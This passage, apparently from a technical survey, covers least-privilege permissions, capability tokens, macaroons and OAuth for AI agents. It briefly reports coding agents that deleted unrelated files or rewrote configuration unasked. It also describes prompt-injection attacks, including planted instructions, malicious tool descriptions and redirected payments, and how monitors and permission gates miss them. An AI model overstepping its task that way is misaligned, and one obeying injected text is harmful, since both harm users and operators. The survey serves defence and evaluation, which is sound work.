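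Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a ceiling on permissions for each job role, a classifier that estimates what the current task needs, and a list of permissions that no agent may hold together. To test the ceilings on paper, Noyan wrote a company policy and labelled 600 synthetic tasks with the permissions they required. At first, 46 tasks needed more than the ceiling allowed. Revising the policy and the tasks together reduced this to 3. Noyan doesn't claim that this shows how the full design would perform.

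The user's request can also serve as the policy. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues object that the web standard OAuth would let an agent make transfers in general when the user asked it only to transfer $100 to Bob. Their system treats the request as permission for the specific operations it implies, and prompts the user about any other call. But Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something the operator prohibits, and that an operator may offer tools a particular user isn't entitled to use. The user and the operator therefore both need to permit the call.

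A task may have no single smallest grant of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30–33% of those for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, any of several minimal grants was enough, and each authorised different operations. Ranking the grants by privilege level often doesn't settle the choice, so someone has to decide which unneeded access is less harmful. Microsoft's own scale, for example, gives the same level to one grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and another that reaches 11.

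It is easier to test whether one particular permission is needed. *Aletheia* (2026) checks the permissions that a repository's rules request for a coding agent by removing one and running the task again. If the task still succeeds, the permission is suspect. The definition of success has to come from outside the rules. Otherwise, a rule could make uploading a file part of the task and so justify permission to upload.

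### Policies written by models

Few people will write rules for every request, so Progent can have a language model write them. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside text.

The policy may need to change as the agent learns more, which is riskier because the new information may contain an attacker's instructions. A model first decides whether the latest call could justify a change, without seeing the call's result. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Progent then compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions.

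Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. The new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The solver looks for a call that the proposed policy $P'$ allows and the current policy $P$ refuses. If it finds none, Progent applies the change automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. For the release agent, replacing "any branch that starts with fix/" with "fix/dates" narrows the policy. Replacing one permitted chat channel with another is an expansion, even though the number of channels stays the same. So the set of allowed calls can never grow without approval, even if an attacker has misled the model that writes the policy.

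Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in what agents read, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. The researchers measured completed tasks and successful attacks, so a wrongly refused call shows up in the results only if the task fails. Writing the policies also takes extra model calls, which add to the running time.

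The approver in these tests accepted every expansion, to represent a careless user, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the 1.0% rate, which came from the quality of the policies the model wrote. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% when the first policy never changed. Refusing all expansions was the safest automatic setting. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero.

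*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct policies and because malicious tool results could cause an update to relax those policies. The solver would flag such a change, so the criticism about updates applies mainly when the approver is careless. The dependence on correct policies is harder to address, because the solver compares a policy with its predecessor and cannot test whether the original was right.

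*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic terminal tasks. A model receives the instruction and the terminal environment, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the task and a set of attacks succeed under the model's policy.

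Leading models often omitted permissions that a task needed and, in the same policies, granted access that was unused or sensitive. Making a model more cautious or more generous overall would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Some wrote broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote tight ones that broke the task.

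Splitting the job into two stages worked better. The model first simulated the task step by step and listed everything it might need, then reviewed each entry critically. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often on every model tested.

These results seem to conflict with Progent's, but the tasks are probably different enough to explain it. A tool called "send message" has an obvious purpose, whereas a terminal command may open a dozen files that its name doesn't reveal. (*Beyond OAuth* (2026) tests PAuth on a different benchmark that is also called AuthBench, with 100 user tasks and 634 adversarial calls.)

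### Checking where a value came from

A rule can check an argument against a fixed value only if someone knows that value in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The agent has to read the bill to find the recipient, and it may also read a message that names a different account. A fraudulent payment to that account would use the same tool and amount as the honest one, so a rule that checks only those would treat both payments the same way.

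ToolFence, by Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, addresses this by recording where each value must come from. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a separate model turns the user's request into rules. It receives only the request and a reviewed set of tool definitions, so a misleading description on a tool server can't influence it. Each rule sets the tool, the kind of effect, the number of uses and a requirement for every argument:

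- **Attested:** the value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- **Derived:** the value must appear in the output of a specified earlier call from the same session.
- **Free:** the agent may choose the value, because it has no bearing on security.

Li and colleagues call these rules capabilities, but they are more like entries on an access-control list than unforgeable references, because the agent never holds them.

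When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks it against the rules. The call runs only if

$$\text{stage OK} \land \text{tool and effect OK} \land \text{arguments OK} \land \text{uses left} > 0.$$

The monitor reserves one use before the call starts, so two simultaneous calls can't both take the last one. In the example, the recipient must come from the bill, so a payment to the account in the message fails the argument check.

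If the first set of rules doesn't cover a necessary step, an isolated model reviews the exact call and can approve a new rule for this task. The agent must then propose the call again and pass the normal check.

ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero with the model Qwen3-max, while the share of attack-free tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On a subset of 200 cases, running time averaged 10.3 seconds, 1.63 times as long as without ToolFence. CaMeL, a stricter design that runs the agent's plan in its own interpreter, also stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it completed only 43.1% of the tasks and took almost 13 times as long as the unprotected agent.

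Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence to measure what each contributed, using the model Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Without the argument checks, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the ability to add rules lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no protection, because the plan was then fixed and blocked too many steps that the tasks needed.

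In a separate test of the added rules, the full set of checks accepted all 227 legitimate proposals and 5 of 285 unauthorised ones. These figures overstate how well the checks work, because the team had added cases of wrong-stage and repeated use to the test set, which the stage and use limits are designed to catch. The five errors came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. ToolFence checks that a value came from the right place, so it can't detect that the person who put it there was deceived.

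### Withholding tools until someone authorises them

Iyer and Babu take the opposite approach with risk-aware causal gating (RACG), which controls which tools the agent has at each step but not the arguments it passes to them. Every tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. A medium- or high-risk tool becomes available only when it is part of the planned route to the goal and a required authorization is already on record. For example, "send email" stays hidden until the record shows a confirmed recipient.

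RACG plans by giving each possible route a score and choosing the lowest:

$$\text{score} = \text{number of steps} + \lambda \times \text{total risk}.$$

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how many extra steps the planner will accept to avoid risk. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a one-step shortcut through a high-risk tool scores 3, so the planner chooses it over a safe five-step route, which scores 5. With $\lambda = 2$, the shortcut scores 9 and the planner chooses the safe route.

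The test set had 182 tasks and 100 tools. The agent was a simple program that followed every malicious instruction if the required tool was available, which is the worst case for any model.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Tasks needing authorization that failed because a tool stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools available | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Only the tools on the planned route | 25% | 100% | 0% |
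| RACG, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0% | 89% | 50% |
| RACG, $\lambda = 2$ | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In Iyer and Babu's experiments, $\lambda$ affected whether tasks finished but not whether attacks succeeded, so their results don't show the trade-off between safety and success that they attribute to it. Attacks failed at every setting tested, because the authorization requirement blocked them whatever the score. When $\lambda$ was low, the planner kept choosing the shortcut, RACG kept the shortcut's tool hidden, and the task stalled. A high setting added steps. Across seven hosted language models, RACG used an average of 2,456 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, compared with 2,101 when the harness simply offered the tools on the planned route.

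All seven models had the same attack rates, 25% without the authorization requirement and zero with it. This uniformity is less impressive given that 20 of the 80 attack tasks contained a shortcut. Iyer and Babu also wrote all the tasks themselves, and they list testing on an independent benchmark as future work. When they let malicious text forge an authorization, the rate under RACG returned to 25%.

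The authorizations can also be weak. In the test set, reading an email counts as approval to delete it, so an authorization can be on record even though nobody consented to the deletion.

### What a low attack rate leaves out

Each team tested its own system, with different models and attacks, so the results can't rank the systems against each other. ToolFence's results on four benchmarks with the same model show how much the choice of test matters:

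| Benchmark | Main kind of attack | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Attack-free tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in data the agent reads | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | Instructions in data and stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

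The first row alone is not enough to show that ToolFence solved the problem. Small success rates also add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attack counts as successful only if it achieves the goal the testers set, but agents can also exceed their task with no attacker involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that deleted unrelated files or rewrote configuration during harmless jobs. Allowing those calls would not raise a policy's attack success rate.

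Tool calls that the policy permits can also cause harm. Progent doesn't address attacks that persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid ones, because the purchase itself is permitted. It also doesn't cover false statements in the agent's written answer. For the release agent, a benchmark that recorded only tool calls would include a permitted chat message but not the merge it triggered. To detect such effects, testers would need to inspect the main branch and production storage after each run, including runs without an attack.

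### Broken tasks and approval fatigue

Narrow permissions suit routine jobs, but people often use agents for work whose steps nobody can predict. An agent tracing a fault may need a file that seemed irrelevant minutes earlier. ToolFence's result without added rules shows that narrow permissions can do more harm than good. *Permission Denied* (2026) examines a similar problem by running 12 coding agents under increasingly strict limits on networks, files and system privileges. It finds that the effects on performance and expense vary between models.

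Asking the user about every exception causes approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they start accepting them without reading. The prompts then interrupt the work without protecting much. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve the vast majority of prompts.

One approach is to fit the initial permissions to the task closely enough that the agent rarely needs an exception, and to have those permissions expire when the task ends. The agent can be allowed to read and search within the project from the start, so that it can investigate freely, while its permission to change things stays narrow. Such open read access doesn't work if the project contains secrets or the agent can send what it reads elsewhere.

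Another option is to let the agent request permission changes and ask a person to approve only those that actually expand its access. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. The burden still depends on how often the policy changes. At that rate, a task with 100 updates would produce about six prompts, each of which the user has to understand. ToolFence sends such requests to a model instead, which saves the user's time but again relies on a judgement that an attacker may influence. Li and colleagues found that the reviewer sometimes approved overly broad permissions because a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the workflow.

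Reusing approved rules reduces the number of reviews further. ToolFence stores the form of an approved rule without its values, for example that a payment's recipient and amount must both come from the user's request. When a later payment uses the same rule, the monitor checks the new recipient and amount against the new request. This cut model reviews from 1.8 to 0.9 per task with no change in attack success. A mistakenly approved rule would also be reused, so someone should be able to inspect and delete the stored rules.

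A classifier can also decide which calls should trigger a prompt, as "auto mode" does in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that auto mode reduces manual prompts but missed 17% of a curated set of 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, partly because the classifier did not examine file edits.

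Approval prompts are most useful for actions that are hard to undo. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for harnesses that run on the user's own machine, lists confirmation among the protections against commands that delete, send or publish something. The release agent's owner could let it edit working branches and run tests without asking, and require approval only for a message that would trigger a merge. The prompt should show the exact branch and commit. The owner would then see one prompt per release, just before the code that ships to customers changes.

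## Capability tokens and delegation to other agents

A policy check compares each call with rules stored outside the agent. In a capability system, the agent can act only through the references it holds, so limiting the agent means controlling which references it receives. The system's security therefore depends on how references spread.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, his doctoral thesis, describes the object-capability model. Programs, files and services are all objects in this model, and one object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. A message can carry further references. There are four ways for an object B to get a reference to an object C:

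- **Initial conditions:** B holds the reference when the system starts.
- **Parenthood:** B creates C, and at that moment only B has a reference to it.
- **Endowment:** an object that already holds a reference to C creates B and gives B the reference at birth.
- **Introduction:** an object that holds references to both B and C sends B a message containing its reference to C.

The owner might start the release agent with a reference to the repository (initial conditions). The agent gets a reference to any new branch it creates (parenthood). It can start a helper that holds a reference to one directory (endowment) and later send that helper a reference to a test log (introduction).

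Under these rules, an agent can never reach production storage if no chain of references, followed in either direction, connects the two. Parenthood and endowment connect a new object only to objects in its creator's own connected group. Introduction adds a reference only between two objects that are already connected through the introducer. None of the rules can therefore join two separate groups. Miller calls this "only connectivity begets connectivity". If a few objects do connect the two groups, any further connection depends on which references those objects pass on.

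Naming a resource isn't one of the four ways to gain access to it. In this model, a file path is data, and data provides information but no access, so an agent that reads the token file's path in a bug report gains no access to the file. The underlying system must also close every other route. C++ doesn't, because a program can turn a number into a working pointer. Ordinary Java doesn't either, because objects with no references to each other can communicate through shared global variables.

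A language model outputs only text, so it can't hold an unforgeable reference. The harness can hold the references in a numbered table and let the model write the numbers, much as a Unix program refers to each open file by a small number. If the table has four entries, a request to read item 9 refers to nothing. This works only if the harness never opens a path just because the model wrote it. A general shell breaks that condition, because its commands open files by name with the permissions of the shell's account.

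### What happens to the confused deputy

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives `cp` two file names. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In the second command, the user's shell opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`. `cat` could do this job with no other access to the file system, although on ordinary Unix it still runs with all of the user's permissions.

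The confused compiler at Tymshare worked like `cp`, and so does an agent that opens whatever path it reads in a bug report. If the harness accepts only references, a stranger's path to a private file is just a string and opens nothing. The agent then can't mistakenly use one party's access on a resource that another party named, unless someone has put the file in the agent's table for another purpose.

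The agent can still misuse access that it properly holds. A bug report could lead the release agent to use its own references to delete a good repair from a working branch. The agent could also post the contents of a file it is allowed to read. Miller and Shapiro describe this as acting as a proxy, which gives the recipient authority to read the file without having permission on it.

An owner can reduce the harm by handing over a narrower reference. For example, the owner could give the release agent a reference to a small program that forwards ordinary messages to the chat channel and drops merge commands. In the object-capability model, restricted access to one object is always full access to another object whose code applies the restriction. The filter has the same weakness as a policy rule that matches text. But if the agent passes its reference to a helper, the filter also applies to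 the helper, and nobody has to write a second rule.

### Three old objections to capabilities

Capability systems have a reputation for theoretical flaws. Miller and colleagues trace it to three beliefs and reject all of them.

"Capability Myths Demolished" first disputes the claim that capabilities and access-control lists are equivalent. It cites differences in the direction of the references, the difficulty of listing short-lived programs, and the power to change access. In the list systems it considers, permission to change one entry on a resource's list generally came with permission to edit the whole list. To share one directory with its helper, the release agent would need the power to admit anyone to that directory. In a capability system, a program manages only the references it holds.

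The second belief is that capabilities can't confine anything, because whoever holds one can give it away. Boebert made an influential version of this argument in 1984. In his example, a trusted program may read both a secret file and a public file, and an untrusted program may write to the public file. The untrusted program stores its write capability in the public file. The trusted program reads the file, picks up the capability, and can now copy secrets into the public file.

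Miller and colleagues reply that the argument treats a capability as ordinary data. Nearly all capability systems separate the two, so a program can have permission to read a file's data without being able to take capabilities out of it. If no channel between the untrusted and trusted programs carries capabilities, the untrusted program can still store its capability in the public file, but the trusted program can't take it out. A program also can't pass anything to another program without a reference to it, so an owner can isolate a program by not giving it references to the others.

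Contrary to the third belief, a capability can be revoked. The giver can't take a reference back from its holder, but can hand over a reference to a forwarding program and later switch that program off. The holder's reference then does nothing.

Miller and colleagues concede that the second and third beliefs are correct for one kind of capability, which its holder can copy and give to anybody, like a key. They cite SPKI, a system of signed certificates, as an example. Boebert's argument also holds in systems where a capability is just a string of bits. These exceptions matter for agents because many tokens passed between web services have these properties.

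### Sending a capability to another machine

On one machine, the operating system or the programming language keeps references where programs can't forge them. A network carries only bits, so a capability has to be sent as data, and cryptography has to prevent forgery. E, a capability programming language, does this with a protocol between machines that don't trust each other. Miller and Shapiro note that these references have somewhat weaker properties than references within a single machine.

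*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a simple design for such tokens as an improvement on web cookies, the small secrets that browsers send to show that somebody has logged in. Whoever holds a macaroon can make another from it that grants less access, without contacting the service that issued the original.

The design uses HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The service keeps a root key $K$ and gives the macaroon an identifier. Each condition $c_i$ on the macaroon, called a caveat, then adds one link to a chain:

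$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the last code in the chain, which serves as its signature.

Suppose that at 14:00 the release agent wants its helper to read one directory for ten minutes. The agent holds a macaroon for a repository called "shop", which the repository server issued with a single caveat. The harness adds three more:

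| Added by | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Repository server | identifier r-4821 | $s_0$, from the root key |
| Repository server | repository = shop | $s_1$, from $s_0$ |
| Release agent's harness | operation = read | $s_2$, from $s_1$ |
| Release agent's harness | directory = docs/release | $s_3$, from $s_2$ |
| Release agent's harness | time < 14:10 | $s_4$, from $s_3$ |

1. The harness sends the helper the five lines of text and $s_4$, and keeps the earlier codes.
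2. At 14:04 the helper asks the server for a file in the directory and presents the macaroon.
3. The server finds the root key from the identifier, computes the chain again and confirms that it ends in $s_4$.
4. It then checks every caveat against the request. All of them hold, so it returns the file.

An attempt to write fails the third line, and a request at 14:11 by the server's clock fails the last one. If the helper deletes the time limit, the chain ends at $s_3$, which the helper has never had and can't work out from $s_4$. The helper can add a caveat, because $s_4$ is the key for the next link. Adding "time < 15:00" would have no effect, since the earlier limit still applies.

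The macaroon limits only the requests that use it. The helper in the release agent's access matrix has standing permission to read every branch, so it can still do so without the macaroon unless the owner removes that permission.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For instance, the repository server might require recent proof from a staff directory that an approver is still on the release team. The client fetches the proof and sends it with the request. Birgisson and colleagues regard these third-party caveats as the main innovation. In their example, an emailed link to a private photograph opens only for members of a group that an unrelated service maintains.

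According to the macaroons paper, only the service with the root key can verify a macaroon, and macaroons have no real advantage over older certificate systems such as SPKI except speed and ease of adoption. In slides on macaroons, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

A macaroon for a whole repository can reintroduce the confused deputy problem. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, explain why this can happen with any grant that covers several resources. The holder has to name the resource separately from the grant, so a stranger's text can supply the name while the agent's grant supplies the access. They propose that the holder derive a token for only the resource it means to use, and send that token instead. The release agent's harness would have to choose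 the resource based on the task and derive the token before the model reads the bug report.

### AgentCap, from policy to gateway

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents that use MCP tools. The system issues a new token for each approved request, and the token lasts only long enough for the call. The agent has no standing access to the tools.

A developer first writes a policy. In a banking example, the rule for sending money covers one action (write) on one resource (transfers) and accepts two declared purposes, paying a bill and sending a payment. The agent must have a trust score of at least 0.8 and already hold a token for checking the balance. Each token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. A compiler turns the policy into the rules that AgentCap loads, and an analyser looks for conflicts between them. In a customer-service policy,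 the analyser found that no agent could delete a customer, because the rule's prerequisite conflicted with a ban on holding two permissions together.

When the model proposes a call, it also declares a purpose. AgentCap then makes seven checks:

1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent for earlier behaviour.
2. The requested capability is in the catalogue.
3. The protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source.
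4. The policy permits the declared purpose.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds a valid token for each prerequisite in the same session.
7. The new token wouldn't give the agent a forbidden combination of capabilities.

The declared purpose is weak evidence, because a misled model can declare any purpose on the list. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use it only to stop a token issued for one purpose from being used for another. The third check does more to stop theft. If a recipient's account number appears only in a document that the policy marks as untrusted, AgentCap refuses the payment, even if the tool and purpose are legitimate.

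If all seven checks pass, the policy engine signs a token that specifies the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of permitted calls. The agent presents the token to a gateway in front of the tool. The gateway forwards the call only if the signature is valid, the token hasn't expired or been revoked, permitted calls remain, the right agent is presenting the token, and the call matches the stated action and resource.

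Every refusal counts as an anomaly and lowers the agent's trust score, which starts at 0.8. An anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, while a normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. With the published payment rule and these default settings, a single refusal, even a mistaken one, would cut the score to 0.56 and block further payments until the agent had completed 79 normal operations.

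### Passing an AgentCap token to a helper

An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. Write $a$ for the action, $r$ for the resource, $b$ for the number of calls, $e$ for the expiry time and $d$ for how many more times someone may delegate the token. A child token, marked with primes, is valid only if

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d.$$

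The delegating agent signs each new link. To verify a chain, AgentCap starts from the token presented and works back to the original. At each step it checks the signature, the conditions above and whether anyone has revoked that link. It never relies on the result of an earlier check.

Under the first two conditions, a release agent with a token for the whole repository couldn't narrow it to one directory for its helper, because the resource has to stay the same. The developer would need to define the directory as a resource in the policy. This restriction means AgentCap doesn't have to determine whether one resource lies inside another, which depends on the service. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), which also proposes signed chains, leaves that comparison to each kind of service. With macaroons, the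 service never compares a child with its parent, because it tests every caveat in the chain directly against the request.

Budgets are hard to enforce in any of these designs. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a travel agent with $5,000 to spend, which gives a flight-booking agent authority over $1,500. If it gave $1,500 to each of four agents, each would be within the parent's limit, but together they could spend $6,000. AgentCap's limit on the number of calls has the same problem. Comparing each child with its parent can't limit the total, so some service has to keep a running count for the whole family of tokens.

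### How well AgentCap worked

The evaluation used AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, InjecAgent. AgentDojo supplied 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. InjecAgent supplied 1,054 attacked cases, from which the researchers also built 51 clean ones. The same tasks and attacks ran with and without AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Drop in clean tasks completed |
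|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks were meant only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from a field that nobody had labelled as trusted or untrusted. Both of these are gaps in the policies, and a company writing its own policies would probably have more.

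Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote these policies themselves, using the tool definitions and the benchmark's task descriptions. They froze the policies before the runs and included no rules aimed at particular attacks, but few companies will have a complete list of tasks in advance. AgentCap completed 78.4% of clean AgentDojo tasks and Progent completed 68.0%, but a model wrote Progent's policies during the run, so the gap partly reflects the difference between human-written and model-written policies. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences such as the 1.3-point gain on AgentDojo may be noise.

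In smaller tests of delegation, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token's permissions or use it in an unrelated session. Verifying a chain of three links took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is not a concern.

### Capabilities as labels on data

CaMeL, the 2025 system that runs an agent's plan in its own interpreter, uses "capability" in another sense. Its capabilities are labels on data values that restrict which tools may receive each value. For example, the label on a draft of unreleased notes might allow sending it to the developers' channel but not to an outside email address. The interpreter checks the label when the plan tries to pass the draft to a tool.

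An object capability determines which resources an agent can use, but even a well-chosen one doesn't stop the agent from reading a file properly and then sending the contents to the wrong place. A CaMeL label addresses this problem by following the information after the agent has obtained it. This protection can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes, as the low share that CaMeL completed in the ToolFence tests shows.

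Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao group CaMeL with Fides and RTBAS, which also use security labels or records of where data came from. Their own check on protected arguments borrows from these systems but covers only the arguments that a policy author has marked.

### OAuth, token exchange and MCP

Most agents that connect to web services today use OAuth. The user logs in to an authorization server and approves a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "read calendar". The server then issues a token that the agent presents to the service. The service defines its own scopes and usually makes them broad, so a token might cover every repository in an account when the task needs only one directory.

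OAuth does more to establish who is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated access and the agent using it. The service can then record that the release agent changed a branch on a particular developer's behalf.

OAuth has an extension called token exchange for delegating to a helper. The release agent sends a request to the authorization server, which applies its policy and returns a token with fewer scopes for the helper. Because every delegation goes through this server, administrators can control delegation centrally. But each delegation requires a message to the server, and the token can be only as narrow as the scopes the server offers. A ten-minute limit is easy to express, but a limit to one directory is possible only if the service has defined a way to request it.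 With a macaroon, the agent can write the directory limit itself, as long as the repository server can check it.

Macaroons and OAuth can work together. Madden's slides describe macaroons that carry OAuth fields as caveats, including the scope, the intended service and the expiry time. If a holder adds an earlier expiry time, the authorization server reports the earlier one.

The first version of MCP had no authentication. A later authorization specification covers access to a server, including a check that a token was meant for that server. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that the November 2025 revision doesn't standardise purposes for individual calls, the origin of arguments or forbidden combinations of access.

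The specification also leaves a gap between the MCP server and the services it uses. After the agent logs in to the server, the server still has to log in to GitHub or whatever service does the work, and South reports that developers often build this second step themselves. If the server uses one broad account for all its clients, it becomes a deputy with access from several sources and has to determine for every call which client's access should apply.

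South considers the existing standards adequate for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation. They are much less adequate when agents delegate to other agents across organisations, because the last service in the chain must verify every step back to the original user without sharing a login system with all the organisations involved.

Several groups have submitted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. Subramanian and Sengupta build on one called the Agent Authorization Profile, which extends OAuth with signed tokens that list an agent's constraints and the trail of grants behind them. Two others cover names for agents and a federated registry of their identities. Subramanian and Sengupta describe all three as drafts, which in the IETF are working documents that expire after six months unless their authors renew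 them. A company that builds on one now may therefore have to change its tokens later.

### When someone copies a token

Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If a token appears in the input to an agent's model, the model can leak it by repeating it in a chat message, a web address or an argument to another tool. Bucci and colleagues doubt that any agent will ever protect its secrets from every cleverly written prompt.

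Narrow tokens limit the damage from theft. A thief who copies the helper's macaroon can only read one directory, and only until 14:10. Birgisson and colleagues suggest lifetimes of seconds for some uses, and caveats that restrict a token to requests from a given network address. South recommends limiting how many times a token can be used as well, because an agent can do a lot before even a short time limit runs out.

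To make a copied token useless, the issuer can bind it to a cryptographic key. The token names the public half of a pair of keys, and the agent's software keeps the private half. Subramanian and Sengupta describe the check:

1. The agent presents its token to a service.
2. The service replies with a random string.
3. The agent's software signs the string with the private key.
4. The service verifies the signature with the public key and accepts the token only if they match.

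A thief who has only the token fails at the third step, and replaying an earlier exchange doesn't work because the string is different each time. The release agent could protect its helper's macaroon this way by adding a caveat that names the helper's key. Key binding fails if the private key is stored with the token. If both were files on the test machine, a command that copied one could copy the other.

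The private key therefore needs its own protection. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a credential wallet, a separate program that holds the keys and tokens outside the model's context. The model sends a request in a fixed format, and the wallet checks the request against its policy and returns a signed proof or a result. The model never receives the private key, so no prompt can make it reveal the key.

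They also recommend that the wallet return the same message for every refusal, so that an attacker can't discover its rules by trying different requests. AgentCap instead returns the reason it refused a call, which helps the agent find a permitted way to finish the task. Identical messages make more sense for a wallet that guards valuable keys, but an agent doing routine work may fail more often if it has to guess what went wrong.

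A wallet doesn't stop a misled model from requesting an operation that the policy permits, and key binding can't stop a helper from making requests for somebody else and passing on the results. Some systems forbid agents to delegate access, to keep it from spreading. Bucci and colleagues argue that such bans backfire, because an agent that can't delegate can still share its credential or relay requests, and both hide who is responsible.

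They reserve the word delegation for access that the giver can revoke separately and that the log attributes to the recipient. Sharing access without both properties is impersonation. If the release agent lends its token to the helper, the repository's log attributes both agents' actions to the release agent, and the owner can't cut off the helper without also cutting off the release agent.

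## Withdrawing a grant

When the release agent's helper has finished the release notes, the owner may want to end its access to the repository. Revoking a grant means changing a record that a later check will use. If the repository checks every request against a list of grants, the owner only has to delete the helper's entry. If it checks only the token the helper presents, the owner has no record to change, and the helper can keep reading until the token expires.

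### What changes and when the next use fails

| Mechanism | What changes | When the next use fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted list entry | The resource's access list | At the next check of the list |
| Forwarding object | The forwarder's connection to the resource | At the next message through the forwarder |
| Deleted descendants | Every capability that came from a given one | Once the kernel has deleted the holder's copy |
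| Expiry | Nothing | When the service's clock passes the stated time |
| Epoch | A version number at the service | At the next comparison of version numbers |
| Online check | The issuer's record | At the next query that a stored answer doesn't cover |
| Pushed notice | The issuer's record, then the service's | After the notice arrives and the service acts on it |

Deleting a list entry doesn't stop a program that has already passed its last check. On Unix, for example, a program with a file open can keep reading it after losing permission. Deleting an entry also doesn't recover anything the agent has copied. If the release agent has already read the deployment token, removing the test-shell account's access to the token file doesn't help, because production storage accepts the token from anybody. The owner has to cancel the token at the storage service and issue a new one for legitimate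 deployments.

In his 1974 doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, David Redell worked out how to design forwarding programs that an owner can switch off. If the release agent reaches the repository through a forwarder and shares its reference with a helper, switching off the forwarder cuts off both. If the agent instead gives the helper a second forwarder that leads to its own, it can cut off the helper alone. The forwarder also has to wrap any references in replies. Otherwise, if the repository replies with a direct reference to a file, the agent can keep using that file after the owner switches off the forwarder.

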